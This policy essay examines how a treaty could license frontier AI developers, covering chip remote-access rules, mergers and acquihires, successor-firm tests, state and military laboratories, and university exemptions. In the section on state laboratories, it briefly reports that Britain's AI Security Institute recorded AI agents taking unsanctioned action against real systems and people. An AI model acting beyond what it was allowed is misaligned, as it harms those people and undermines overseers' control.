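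BIS had also begun to control remote users through conditions on chip sales. A January rule on sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) required buyers to check their customers and keep out unauthorised remote users, but this helped only with chips sold under those conditions.

On 19 November 2026 a new rule extended the controls to renting more generally. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those same countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that work as a single linked system. It also applies if a data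 centre starts serving such customers after buying the chips.

Total processing performance is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. If they ran for a year at 40% of full speed, they would perform almost 10^25 operations, about half of what Belfield estimates GPT-4 took to train. A training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which California's law applies, would take them more than ten years.

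The threshold is low enough to prevent a frontier training run at one data centre, but it allows a good deal of useful research. A Chinese developer could also rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators and run different experiments at each. If it joined the sites for a single run, they might count as linked.

### What the remote-access rule fixes, and what it does not

The list identifies companies by name, whereas the new rule extends the headquarters test to rented chips, so a Chinese developer gains nothing by changing its name. Even Honor, which the Affiliates Rule would have missed, would need to stay below the threshold. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

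The new rule followed an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion.

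Other deals seem to have been legal. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres, a Californian company in which Inspur had a stake, had sold servers with about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips to an Indonesian telecoms company. A Shanghai AI start-up was to use them remotely. The Affiliates Rule would not have stopped the sale, because it covered only foreign companies. The remote-access rule might have stopped it, because the start-up's headquarters was in China and 2,300 such chips are far above its threshold.

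Some critics think the government acted too slowly. Members of Congress had complained for years about the cloud loophole, and the House had already passed a bill to close it. ABC News reported that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that commerce secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, diplomacy delayed this control, much as it led to the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Unusually, BIS's own announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule.

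The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre projects "contestable" and urges companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule combines linked sites. Data centres that already serve customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Wiley, another law firm, notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not abandoned it.

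The rule still relies on private companies to find out who their customers are. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its requirement for "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership or control. A data centre in Malaysia may have no better access to a closed company register than a government does, and it has a commercial reason not to investigate thoroughly. The rule also gives the United States no power over a data centre that uses only Chinese chips.

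A test based on headquarters suits a country that wants to hold back a rival, but it would work poorly in a treaty because a careful developer in Beijing would count as a danger and a reckless one in California would not. China would be very unlikely to join an agreement on those terms. Negotiators could keep the rule's checks on large customers but have data centres check whether a customer has a licence instead of checking its nationality, much as Trager and colleagues propose.

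### Who has to find whom

The American rules and a developer licence differ mainly in who has to discover the facts and what happens until somebody does.

| Rule | Who has to establish the facts | Position of a newly created company |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | The government | Free to buy until BIS names it |
| Affiliates Rule (suspended) | The exporter | Restricted at once if listed organisations own half of it |
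| Remote-access rule | The chip supplier and the data centre | Restricted at once, above the threshold, if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a covered country |
| Developer licence | The developer | Barred from frontier development until the authority approves it |

The first row explains most of the list's failures. Delay benefits the company, because it can keep buying while officials gather facts. Under a licence, delay hurts the developer, so it has a reason to explain its ownership quickly and clearly.

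Checking customers would also be easier. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter has to work out whether a customer is one of perhaps 20,000 companies, most of which are on no official list. If an agreement licensed ten or twenty developers, a cloud company would only have to check its customer against those names before selling a very large amount of computing power for AI training. A newly created company would not be on the list, but it could still lie about what the computing power was for or split its orders, so suppliers would have to watch for both.

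Governments have good reasons for not requiring a licence for everything. With a list, they can leave thousands of harmless companies alone, and officials must produce some evidence before they interfere with anybody. A licence requirement burdens innocent developers too, which is another reason to confine it to a few very large ones.

An agreement would probably still need a list for developers that refuse to apply, especially those in countries outside the agreement. Governments would find it hard to agree on the names if each listing required proof of dangerous conduct, because much of the evidence would come from intelligence they did not want to share. Even one government's four departments could not agree on whether to list Honor. It would be much easier to agree on whether a developer has a licence, and the parties could make the lack of one sufficient grounds for listing any developer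 that trained above the threshold.

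## Mergers, asset transfers and successor firms

A licensing authority approves a particular organisation after checking its owners, staff and security, all of which can change within weeks. The developer may merge with another company, sell its models, move abroad, go bankrupt or lose nearly all its staff to a rival. In each case, an agreement has to settle whether anyone may continue under the old licence and who owes the duties that came with it.

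Permission should not pass automatically to a buyer, but duties should pass to whoever takes over the work. Otherwise, an organisation that could never have qualified could buy a licence holder, and a developer could escape an unwelcome order from its regulator by moving the work to a new company.

### Consent before control changes

In the United States, section 50.80 of the federal regulations on reactors (eCFR, *Transfer of licenses*) forbids transferring a reactor licence "either voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly" through a transfer of control unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees in writing. "Indirectly" covers the sale of a company that owns the licence holder, and "involuntarily" covers a creditor taking over.

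The proposed new holder must give much the same information about its identity, technical ability and finances as a first-time applicant. It must also explain the deal and its purpose. The NRC notifies interested persons, including the existing holder, and approves the transfer if the new holder is qualified and the transfer is otherwise lawful.

The rule has not stopped power companies from making deals. According to the NRC's *Reactor License Transfers*, the agency has reviewed more than 115 transfer applications since it approved the sale of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1999. But AI companies are used to moving faster and would probably complain more about the wait.

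A duty to give notice is less burdensome than a consent requirement, but weaker. New York will require large developers to update their disclosure statements when they transfer a model, so officials will learn of the transfer but get no power to block it. Notice seems enough for a new minority investor or a new head of security. A change of control should require consent, because officials can't easily reverse one after the companies have shared their models and code.

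### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, went through two mergers within eleven months without leaving Musk's control. It bought the social media company X in March 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk announced the second deal on the day it took effect, which a consent rule would have made impossible.

Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) reports that SpaceX used two intermediary companies in Nevada to buy xAI and kept it as a wholly owned subsidiary with its own debts, contracts and legal liabilities. Under xAI's debt contracts, a change of control could have forced it to repay billions of dollars early, but the structure ensured that the purchase did not count as one. The structure also protected SpaceX from claims against xAI.

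A developer licence would therefore have stayed with xAI unless the agreement had a rule on indirect transfers. Even with such a rule, Musk's lawyers could have argued that control never changed. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both mergers as transactions between companies "under common control". SpaceX also told investors in the filing that Musk would still be able to decide shareholder votes after its public offering.

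That argument is fair about who is in control. But the new structure also affects who pays if something goes wrong, which an authority would want to know. SpaceX can direct xAI's research and take its profits without necessarily owing anything to people whom xAI harms. An authority with a right of consent could have approved the deal on condition that SpaceX guaranteed xAI's obligations.

An agreement should therefore require consent whenever a new company enters the chain of control, even if the same person remains at the top. Lenders may be content to exempt the founder's other companies, since they mainly want their money back, but a safety regulator has wider concerns. The developer's next change was only to its name, which became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. A simple notice would be enough for a change like that.

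### Asset sales and bankruptcy

A developer can also sell its models and equipment instead of its shares. In American law, a company that buys another's assets does not usually take on the seller's liabilities. Exceptions include cases where the buyer agrees to take them on or is really the old company under a new name. Without a special rule, the seller would keep the licence and its duties while the buyer had the model.

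The simplest safeguard is a licence condition that would let the seller transfer the unreleased weights of a frontier model only to an organisation the authority had approved to hold them. The buyer would also have to accept any unfinished duties, such as an outside evaluation the seller had promised to complete.

Bankruptcy complicates asset transfers because a liquidator has to raise money for creditors, and the highest bidder may be the least careful. Someone also has to look after the assets until they are sold. After the cross-Channel ferry company SeaFrance stopped sailing in November 2011, 190 employees kept its ships ready for a buyer, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Société Coopérative de Production SeaFrance SA v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2015).

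A bankrupt developer would need fewer people to guard its servers, but somebody would still have to pay them. Creditors might reasonably object to spending the developer's remaining money on security. American reactor owners must set aside funds to dismantle their plants, and an AI authority could require developers to keep a reserve for protecting the weights. If no qualified buyer appeared, the authority would need the power to have the weights deleted or to take custody of them.

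### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, began in China. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), it raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, where its parent company, Butterfly Effect, re-incorporated. Meta later bought it for more than $2 billion.

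China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems from the beginning of June 2026, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). By 12 June it had cut all operational and data-sharing ties, Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. In August Manus cancelled the acquisition and resumed independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

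Even if the two companies separated their computers and deleted data, their engineers would still know what they had learned from each other. This is a strong practical argument for requiring consent before a deal closes.

Singapore did not object to China's order blocking the deal between Meta and Manus. China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports that Chee Hong Tat, a Singaporean minister, said the order broke no local law. Chee added that a technology company's home government, not Singapore, decides on national security grounds whether the company may leave.

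Manus is known for an agent that relies on other companies' models, so it might not have needed a developer licence. If it had held a Chinese one, that licence would not have been valid in Singapore, which would have had to examine the company for itself. Such a move could leave the developer unsupervised by either country for a time. An agreement could prevent this by keeping the old authority responsible until the new one had issued a licence and received the files on the developer.

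It is less clear whether the old authority should be able to refuse. China Money Network presents the order as an effort to keep American firms from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property, which has little to do with safety. If the agreement let governments refuse for any reason, some would use it to keep valuable companies. The agreement could allow refusal only if the new country was unable to supervise the developer, and a move to a non-party would end the licence. But governments would surely keep their separate national security powers, so a developer could satisfy the agreement and still be unable to leave.

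### Hiring the team without buying the company

Inflection AI developed a chatbot called Pi and the models behind it. The company said it had used about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for full duties, to train its Inflection-2 model. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, without buying the company.

Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million to license its models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring of its staff, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Microsoft also agreed to lend some of the engineers back temporarily because Inflection needed their technical help.

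Inflection kept its name, chatbot and intellectual property. If it had held a developer licence, it would have kept that too, even though nearly everyone whose skill had justified the licence now worked for Microsoft. A company in this position might attract a buyer who wanted a licence but could not have obtained one honestly.

Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024, and American Action Forum reports that about 66% of Adept's employees joined Amazon along with the founders. That August, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired both of its founders, but reportedly only about 30 of its roughly 130 employees. Character.AI would have kept any licence it held and most of its staff, but the authority would have had good reason to check who was now in charge of research.

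In July 2025 Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Windsurf, a coding company, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Three days later Cognition, another coding company, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand and most of its staff. A developer licence held by Windsurf would have stayed with the company that Cognition bought, subject to consent, even though Google had hired the people who led its research.

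American regulators have been slow to act on acquihires. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) explains that these deals often avoid formal merger review because the larger company does not acquire the smaller one. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said his agency was starting to examine whether companies used them to get around that review. Regulators had scrutinised several of the deals but had not unwound any, according to The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). In February three senators urged the commission and the Justice Department not to let large technology companies avoid the usual reviews, Senator Warren's office (2026) announced.

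### When a group of employees is a business

British merger law offers a better tool, developed in the SeaFrance case. In July 2012 the owner of the Channel Tunnel bought three of SeaFrance's ships. A cooperative of former employees supplied the crews, and the service resumed in August. Between 80% and 90% of the staff had worked for SeaFrance. The new operators argued that they had only bought ships and hired unemployed sailors.

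The Supreme Court disagreed and looked for "economic continuity". A buyer has acquired a business, rather than a collection of assets, if two conditions hold:

- The buyer got more than it could have obtained by buying equipment and hiring people separately on the market.
- The extra benefit came from the old business having used those assets together.

The longer the business has been closed, the harder it is to meet either condition. But a short closure does not by itself decide whether the conditions are met, and neither does the old company having dismissed its staff before the new one hired them. British regulators had also treated the tunnel company and the cooperative as a single buyer because they were acting together. That approach would matter for AI because a developer could send its model weights to one new company and its researchers to another.

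Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applied the test to Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection. Microsoft argued that the employees had individually chosen to resign, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that Inflection still controlled its own technology. The CMA replied in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that Microsoft had paid for a waiver of claims over the hiring before it made the offers. It also found that Microsoft had gained a team with shared projects and ways of working, which it could not have done by hiring the same number of strangers. The CMA concluded that a team with the relevant know-how can be a business even without other assets.

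The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal in September 2024, since Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. That finding would not help a licensing authority decide whether Microsoft should take over Inflection's duties, because an unpopular chatbot can still run on a dangerous model.

American labour law also attaches duties to successors. In *Fall River Dyeing* (1987), a former executive and a customer of a failed textile firm had started a new company with much of the old firm's equipment. Most of the new company's workers came from the old firm. The US Supreme Court found "substantial continuity" between the two businesses and required the new company to bargain with the old firm's union. The case is a useful precedent because it concerned continuing duties, whereas merger law governs whether a deal is allowed.

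### A licensed firm empties itself

Suppose a licensed developer, L, has 500 researchers. Its regulator has ordered it to fix a security weakness and have its newest model tested by outsiders. Within three months, L transfers the model's weights, the training code and its computing contract to a new company, N. N also hires 350 of L's researchers and 50 people from elsewhere. N's investors have no stake in L, and the two companies share no directors.

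L and N are separate entities under every ownership test, because neither owns any part of the other and no person or company controls both. N has no revenue and spent nothing last year. It would need its own licence if it planned a large enough training run, but it might say it only intended to operate and adjust an existing model. The order to fix the security weakness would still bind L, which no longer has the model.

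A continuity test gives a very different picture:

| What N has | Share that came from L |
|---|---|
| Weights of its frontier model | 100% |
| Training code | 100% |
| Contracted computing power | 100% |
| Researchers | 350 of 400, or 87.5% |

N also meets both of the Supreme Court's conditions. It could not have bought a working frontier laboratory on the open market in three months, and the researchers are especially valuable to N because they already know this model and code. The authority should treat N as L's successor. N would have to fix the weakness and arrange the outside test, but it could not train a new model until the authority had approved it.

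### Leaving ordinary hiring alone

The staff figure depends heavily on whether the authority divides by the old firm's staff or the new firm's. N took 70% of L's researchers, and they make up 87.5% of N's researchers. If a technology giant with 6,000 researchers had hired the same 350 people, they would still be 70% of L's researchers but only 5.5% of the giant's enlarged research staff. Under a test like the one in *Fall River Dyeing*, which depends on whether most of the new workforce came from the old firm, the giant would not be a successor. A start-up founded by ten people who left L would be a successor, because they would make up its entire staff.

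It therefore seems better to measure the share of the old developer's researchers who moved. The ten friends are only 2% of L's researchers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and a sensible test should not have made Anthropic responsible for OpenAI's duties. The company would still have needed its own licence once it planned a frontier model.

A threshold of 25% within twelve months would leave plenty of room for normal recruitment. If L lost 20% of its researchers in a year and one rival hired a third of them, that rival would have taken 33 people, or under 7%. Even above 25%, the authority should presume continuity only if unreleased weights, training code or similar assets moved too, or if the companies had made a deal about the hiring, since ordinary employers don't pay a competitor for permission to recruit its staff.

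| What leaves L within a year | Result |
|---|---|
| 350 researchers, weights, code and computing contract, all to N | N is presumed to be a successor |
| 350 researchers to N, weights and code to N's partner | Both are presumed to be one successor |
| 300 researchers to N after a quarrel, with no deal and no technology | The authority investigates but presumes nothing |
| 40 researchers to a rival | Ordinary hiring |
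| Computing contract alone, to a weather forecaster | No continuity |

The third case is the most difficult. By the CMA's reasoning, those 300 people could be a business by themselves, and they could probably rebuild much of L's work. But they may have left because they thought L was reckless, and making their new employer answer for L's failures would discourage such departures. The authority could instead require N to register and apply for its own licence before it reached the usual thresholds.

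Any fixed percentage also gives companies a reason to stop just below it. Google reportedly hired about 23% of Character.AI's employees, which would be under the 25% threshold, though it probably hired a higher share of the researchers. The authority should count researchers rather than all staff, and it should be able to find continuity below 25% if it can prove that the companies coordinated the move.

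L still has a licence but has lost its model, its computing power and most of the people the authority assessed. A licensed developer should have to report within days if it loses a quarter of its researchers, whatever the reason, and should not start another frontier training run until officials have checked that the remaining researchers can do it safely.

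## State laboratories and military programmes

Governments also train AI models or pay companies to do it for them. A government that owns a developer can move its researchers, chips and weights to another institute by decree, with no sale or hiring deal for a licensing authority to approve. The government also usually appoints the people who run the authority. Older treaties have mostly dealt with this problem by exempting state or military work from licensing, though some provided for other ways of monitoring it.

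### Why a state struggles to license itself

If a defence ministry's laboratory ignores a security order and the authority fines it $100 million, the laboratory pays from its public budget and the money goes back to the treasury. The next year, the ministry asks for $100 million more. Unless parliament refuses, the fine leaves nobody worse off. The authority could withdraw the licence instead, but that would stop a project the prime minister may consider vital to national security. The kind of legal independence the nuclear treaty requires can protect a regulator from a ministry that promotes an industry, but it protects the regulator less well from the head of government.

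Fines on a government work better when a different government collects them, provided the government being fined has agreed to pay. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), Ohio wanted to fine the US Energy Department for pollution at a federal uranium plant. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not waived the federal government's immunity from fines for past violations. Congress waived it for hazardous waste later that year. An AI treaty could let an international body fine member states, though few governments would agree to that.

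Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle. Inspectors at a military laboratory need security clearances from that laboratory's government and can publish little of what they find, so other countries would know only that one part of a foreign government had approved another.

This would matter less if state laboratories were reliably safer than companies, but there is little reason to assume they are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, in ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute exists to make AI safer, and it published an account of what happened. A weapons laboratory might not share that purpose or disclose such incidents.

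### What older regimes exempt

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs limits opiates and similar drugs to medical and scientific uses. Article 29 requires manufacturers to have a licence, except where a "State enterprise" makes the drugs (United Nations, 1964). Articles 30 and 31 make the same exception for trade, imports and exports. The exception suited the Soviet Union and its allies, where the state owned the drug factories.

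The treaty fills the gap by limiting the total amount of each drug a country may make. Each year a government sends an international board an estimate of how much of each drug the country will need, and later reports how much its factories made and its people used. Output from state factories and private firms counts towards the same national limit. Suppose a country may make 1,000 kilograms of a drug, but its state factory makes 700 and private firms make 500. Whatever remains of the extra 200 kilograms at the end of the year is subtracted from the next year's limit.

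State enterprises must also have qualified managers, and government bodies must keep records of every quantity of drugs they acquire or pass on. If the board suspects that a country is seriously endangering the treaty's aims, it can ask for an explanation and then call for changes. As a last resort, it can recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with that country.

Armed forces get a further exemption. A government must report the drugs it acquires for "special purposes", which are largely military, but not how much it holds in its special stocks. The board therefore has some idea of how much goes into these stocks, but it may not question or comment on the special-purpose figures.

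An AI agreement could copy this by having each government declare how much computing power its secret programmes used, without revealing what they did with it. The comparison is limited because an army uses up its morphine but can copy a model's weights as often as it likes. Counting computing power would therefore do little about a dangerous model that already existed.

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* defines its scope by a plant's purpose instead of its ownership. It covers any "land-based civil nuclear power plant", so a state-owned power company needs a licence like any other operator. It does not cover warship reactors or weapons factories, which each government supervises as it sees fit. A 1997 treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste also excludes material in military programmes, but it applies once a government permanently transfers that material to a purely civilian programme.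 The same rule would suit the weights of a model that leaves a military laboratory.

The United States makes a similar division at home. The NRC licenses commercial reactors, while the Energy Department largely regulates nuclear safety at its own weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Sandia. The department can fine most of the contractors that run these laboratories, though it also pays them. In 1988, after safety problems at several ageing weapons plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to watch the department. The board can investigate and make recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject, but it can't issue orders or fines. In 2018 the department restricted the board's access to information, and Congress strengthened the board's rights the following year.

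A board like this would be useful for a state AI laboratory because the board's staff have clearances and can look at the work itself. But it depends heavily on a legislature that will defend it, which many countries lack. Foreign governments would also have to trust its findings without checking them.

### State developers in 2026

The best-documented state programme is the American Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the programme, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). It had 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, in fields including fusion energy and nuclear fuel (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos,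 Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*).

The Genesis computing platform could support large-scale model training, which Nuclear Engineering International's *Trump launches Genesis AI science drive* lists among its required uses. For now, however, the laboratories seem mainly to adapt models made by companies. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes AI agents built on the best reasoning models from American industry. It also describes plans for frontier models tuned for the department and for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, along with specialised models for subjects such as chemistry and materials.

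One Genesis model, Genesis-Science-1, shows how hard it can be to identify the developer. It will be an open-weight model for scientific research, so anyone will be able to download its weights. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) explains that Arcee, a private company, has secured the computing power and will handle the training, but that the project is joint with the department and its laboratories. Arcee and the department might therefore both count as developers, and an exemption for the department should not automatically cover Arcee.

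The new model may not be very large. Arcee's earlier Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), and Arcee trained it on roughly 17 trillion tokens. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that training took about 1.3×10^24 FLOP. A Genesis model trained with that much compute would exceed the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft but fall far short of the EU's 10^25 threshold for full duties.

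The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* promises that the model will run approved tools in isolated environments and that people will approve decisions about safety, security and publication. It leaves each institution that uses the model to design and enforce its own controls. These precautions are sensible, but a laboratory that follows them is still regulating itself. The Institute for Law & AI saw the order that launched Genesis as an opportunity to modernise oversight of research that could be misused, particularly in biotechnology.

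China has several state-backed institutes that train large models, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1, a scientific model with 241 billion parameters. The laboratory started from Alibaba's Qwen3 and trained it on another 5 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, this extra training took less than 10^24 FLOP, but Alibaba had already used several times as much to train Qwen3. A treaty that counted only the laboratory's own training would therefore greatly underestimate the compute used to make the model.

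In the United Arab Emirates, Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train. G42, a technology company chaired by the country's national security adviser, may become a more important developer. It is building a data centre campus with American partners, with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about what Belfield thought the biggest training run of 2030 might need. Much of that capacity is for American customers, but no other small state is likely to have access to so much computing power.

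Judging by public evidence, state laboratories train smaller models than the leading companies do. That evidence excludes secret programmes, which are the ones other governments would most like to know about.

### Defence exclusions in AI laws

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. It does apply if somebody later uses such a system for civilian work, or if a system is sold for both military and civilian use. The Act's duties for general-purpose models generally begin when a developer puts a model on the EU market, so a model that an army trained and kept to itself would probably not be subject to them even without the exclusion.

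The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence and does not require its parties to cover work that protects national security. California's SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Many other countries have few rules from which a state laboratory would need an exemption. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, none of them home to a frontier developer, and found that none of those outside the EU had a law requiring model developers to carry out evaluations.

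### Five ways to treat state programmes

Negotiators could choose among at least five rules, or combine them.

| Rule | What other countries could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption: state laboratories need a developer licence | Whatever the national authority reports | The authority may not dare to refuse |
| A civilian-only agreement | Nothing about military work | Governments can call civilian work military |
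| Declaration without inspection | Declared figures, against satellite images and chip sales | A government can lie |
| A direct duty on the state | Whatever international inspectors may see | Military powers may not sign |
| An exempt multinational laboratory | Members see the work from inside | Other countries have to trust the members |

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how an agreement without inspections can fail. The Soviet Union joined it in 1975 and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Members began to exchange annual declarations in 1987, but Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. Declarations should work better for AI because a large data centre is much easier to spot from space than a laboratory growing anthrax, though they would still not reveal what was being trained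 there.

A duty placed directly on states avoids the problem of a state licensing itself, because each government answers to the others. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another proposal for a halt, limits governments' own training runs as well as companies'. Exceptions need a two-thirds vote (ten votes) of a fifteen-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, but together they could not grant themselves an exception or block one for another state. The draft suggests exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medicine but does not mention defence. It is hard to imagine the United States, China or Russia accepting these terms.

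Someone would also have to inspect the military sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can visit military sites, but the host may cover sensitive displays and log off computers to protect unrelated secrets. At an AI laboratory, inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves. The draft relies partly on "chip-use verification", methods of distinguishing permitted from prohibited work on a chip. These methods are new, and it would be difficult for them to convince foreign inspectors without revealing military data.

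### A laboratory shared between governments

Several proposals would reserve the riskiest training for an international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP. It would bar everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5×10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would set the lower limit at 10^24 FLOP and let only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) exceed it.

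The case for exempting a laboratory run jointly by several countries from national licensing is that its members would watch each other. Chinese and American engineers working on the same model would probably notice if either government tried to misuse it. But all the members would want their expensive project to succeed, and might agree too easily that a risk was acceptable. Countries outside the project would share the danger without having a say in those decisions.

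A multinational AI laboratory may not need an exemption from licensing. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, belongs to China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. It has the legal immunities of an international organisation, but its members agreed that it would follow French nuclear safety law, and it holds a French licence. In January 2022 the French regulator held up part of the reactor's assembly because it wanted more evidence on matters including radiation shielding. A multinational AI laboratory could likewise agree to follow its host country's licensing law. The host's regulator might even find it easier to refuse a licence to a joint project of several governments than to one run by its own country's army.

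### Moving work into state contracts

A military exemption would give companies a way around the licence. A developer that failed to get a licence could offer the same training run to a defence ministry as a research contract. The ministry would get an advanced model, and the company would keep its team together and learn things it could later use in commercial products. If the exemption covered private contractors, as the EU's does, the company could do this openly.

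The Genesis Mission shows how easily civilian and military work can mix. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists its aims as energy, scientific discovery and national security, all on one platform. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing to a package of AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion. If military work were exempt from licensing, officials could plausibly describe much of this work as military, though there is no sign that the companies are contributing to avoid regulation.

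Supporters of an exemption reply that the great powers will not sign without one. Past practice mostly supports them, since the drug treaty, the nuclear safety treaty and the main AI laws all make allowances for the state or its armed forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention does bind the military, but it bans a weapon that the major powers were ready to give up, and few generals are ready to give up AI. An agreement without the United States and China would cover hardly any frontier developers, so even a generous exemption might be worth accepting.

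This is a good argument for letting governments keep military secrets, but it does not show that their contractors need to be exempt. A company training a frontier model for an army could still be required to hold a developer licence, with inspectors who have security clearance checking its security and safety procedures. Any model it later adapted for civilian customers would need the same approval as one trained without military funding.

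Governments could also declare their military computing power, as they already do with drugs, and count it towards a national limit if the agreement set one. If the limit were 10^27 operations a year and the army declared 4×10^26, the country's licensed developers would have to share the remaining 6×10^26 and would have a commercial reason to object whenever the army wanted more. An army that under-reported its use would avoid those objections, but it would have to hide the chips and electricity from other countries' intelligence services.

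## Universities, open-source groups and decentralised training

A licence needs a holder, and the holder is easy to identify when a company or a ministry trains a model. It is harder to identify when a model comes from several universities working together, from volunteers who have never formed an organisation, or from strangers who link their computers over the internet. In 2026 these projects were far behind the leading companies, so an agreement limited to frontier models would hardly affect them yet. Negotiators still need rules for them, because a developer that was refused a licence could call itself a community project, and because training over the internet is growing quickly.

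### Research exemptions

The text of California's SB 53 published by AGORA contains no exemption for universities and could treat a university more harshly than a start-up. The law's heavier duties and civil penalties apply only above a revenue threshold of $500 million. Few start-ups earn that much, but a big research university with a hospital can. The legislature presumably had technology companies in mind.

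New York does have an exemption, a difference that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing centre that the state's universities share, without requiring its work to be academic. Columbia University is therefore exempt when it does academic research on AI, but Princeton, in New Jersey, would not be if it released a frontier model in New York. This exemption would be hard to copy in a treaty because it depends on where a university is located.

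An academic exemption also needs a rule for models that leave the university. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains that under the 2025 version of New York's bill, if a university transferred all its rights in a frontier model, the new owner took on a large developer's duties. The amended law's exemption has no such clause, and the law defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a model or initiated the training. A company that bought a finished model from a university might therefore have no duties under the law, though a court could decide that building a model for sale was not academic research.

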